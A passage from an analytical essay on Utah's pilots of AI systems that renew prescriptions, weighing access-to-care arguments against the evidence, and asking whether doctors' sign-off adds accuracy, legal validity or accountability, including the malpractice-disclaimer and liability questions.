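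The companies mainly argue that the alternative to AI is often no care. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and has to skip doses. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month.

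The state makes a similar case in its memo. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and researchers have linked failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. With conventional refills, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

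These are good reasons to compare AI with the care people actually receive, but the death toll is weak evidence that automated refills help. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects, forgetfulness or price. The state would need to show that patients with access to the system miss fewer doses, and it had no such evidence when it published its early results.

### Accuracy, permission and responsibility

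A doctor's approval may improve the decision, satisfy a legal requirement, or give an injured patient someone to hold responsible. Showing that it does each of these requires different evidence.

Whether a doctor's approval improves decisions depends on who was right when doctors changed the AI's recommendation. The rate of disagreement alone cannot show who was right, as is also the case when judges overrule a bail algorithm. Doctors reviewing Doctronic's refills agreed with the system as often as with each other, so their approval may add little in ordinary cases, though it could still prevent a rare serious error.

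The law can still require a doctor's approval where that approval adds nothing. Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor, including those that no doctor has seen. The state counts a refill as approved if the system follows a protocol that doctors set. The system then decides the individual case under a doctor's licence, which makes the prescription valid.

Responsibility is a stronger reason for involving people, since a patient can't sue a program or ask a licensing board to discipline it. In its original terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for refills. The state's agreement with Nolla forbids such disclaimers. Companies in the prescribing pilots must carry malpractice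 insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds.

An insured company can compensate a patient even if no doctor approved the case. Patients may also want a person who can explain what happened and who could lose their licence for carelessness. But a doctor whose name is on thousands of prescriptions they never saw can do little to prevent an individual mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. Doctors in this position can reasonably be held responsible for the protocol and for checking samples, and the company for errors that only a review of every case would have caught.
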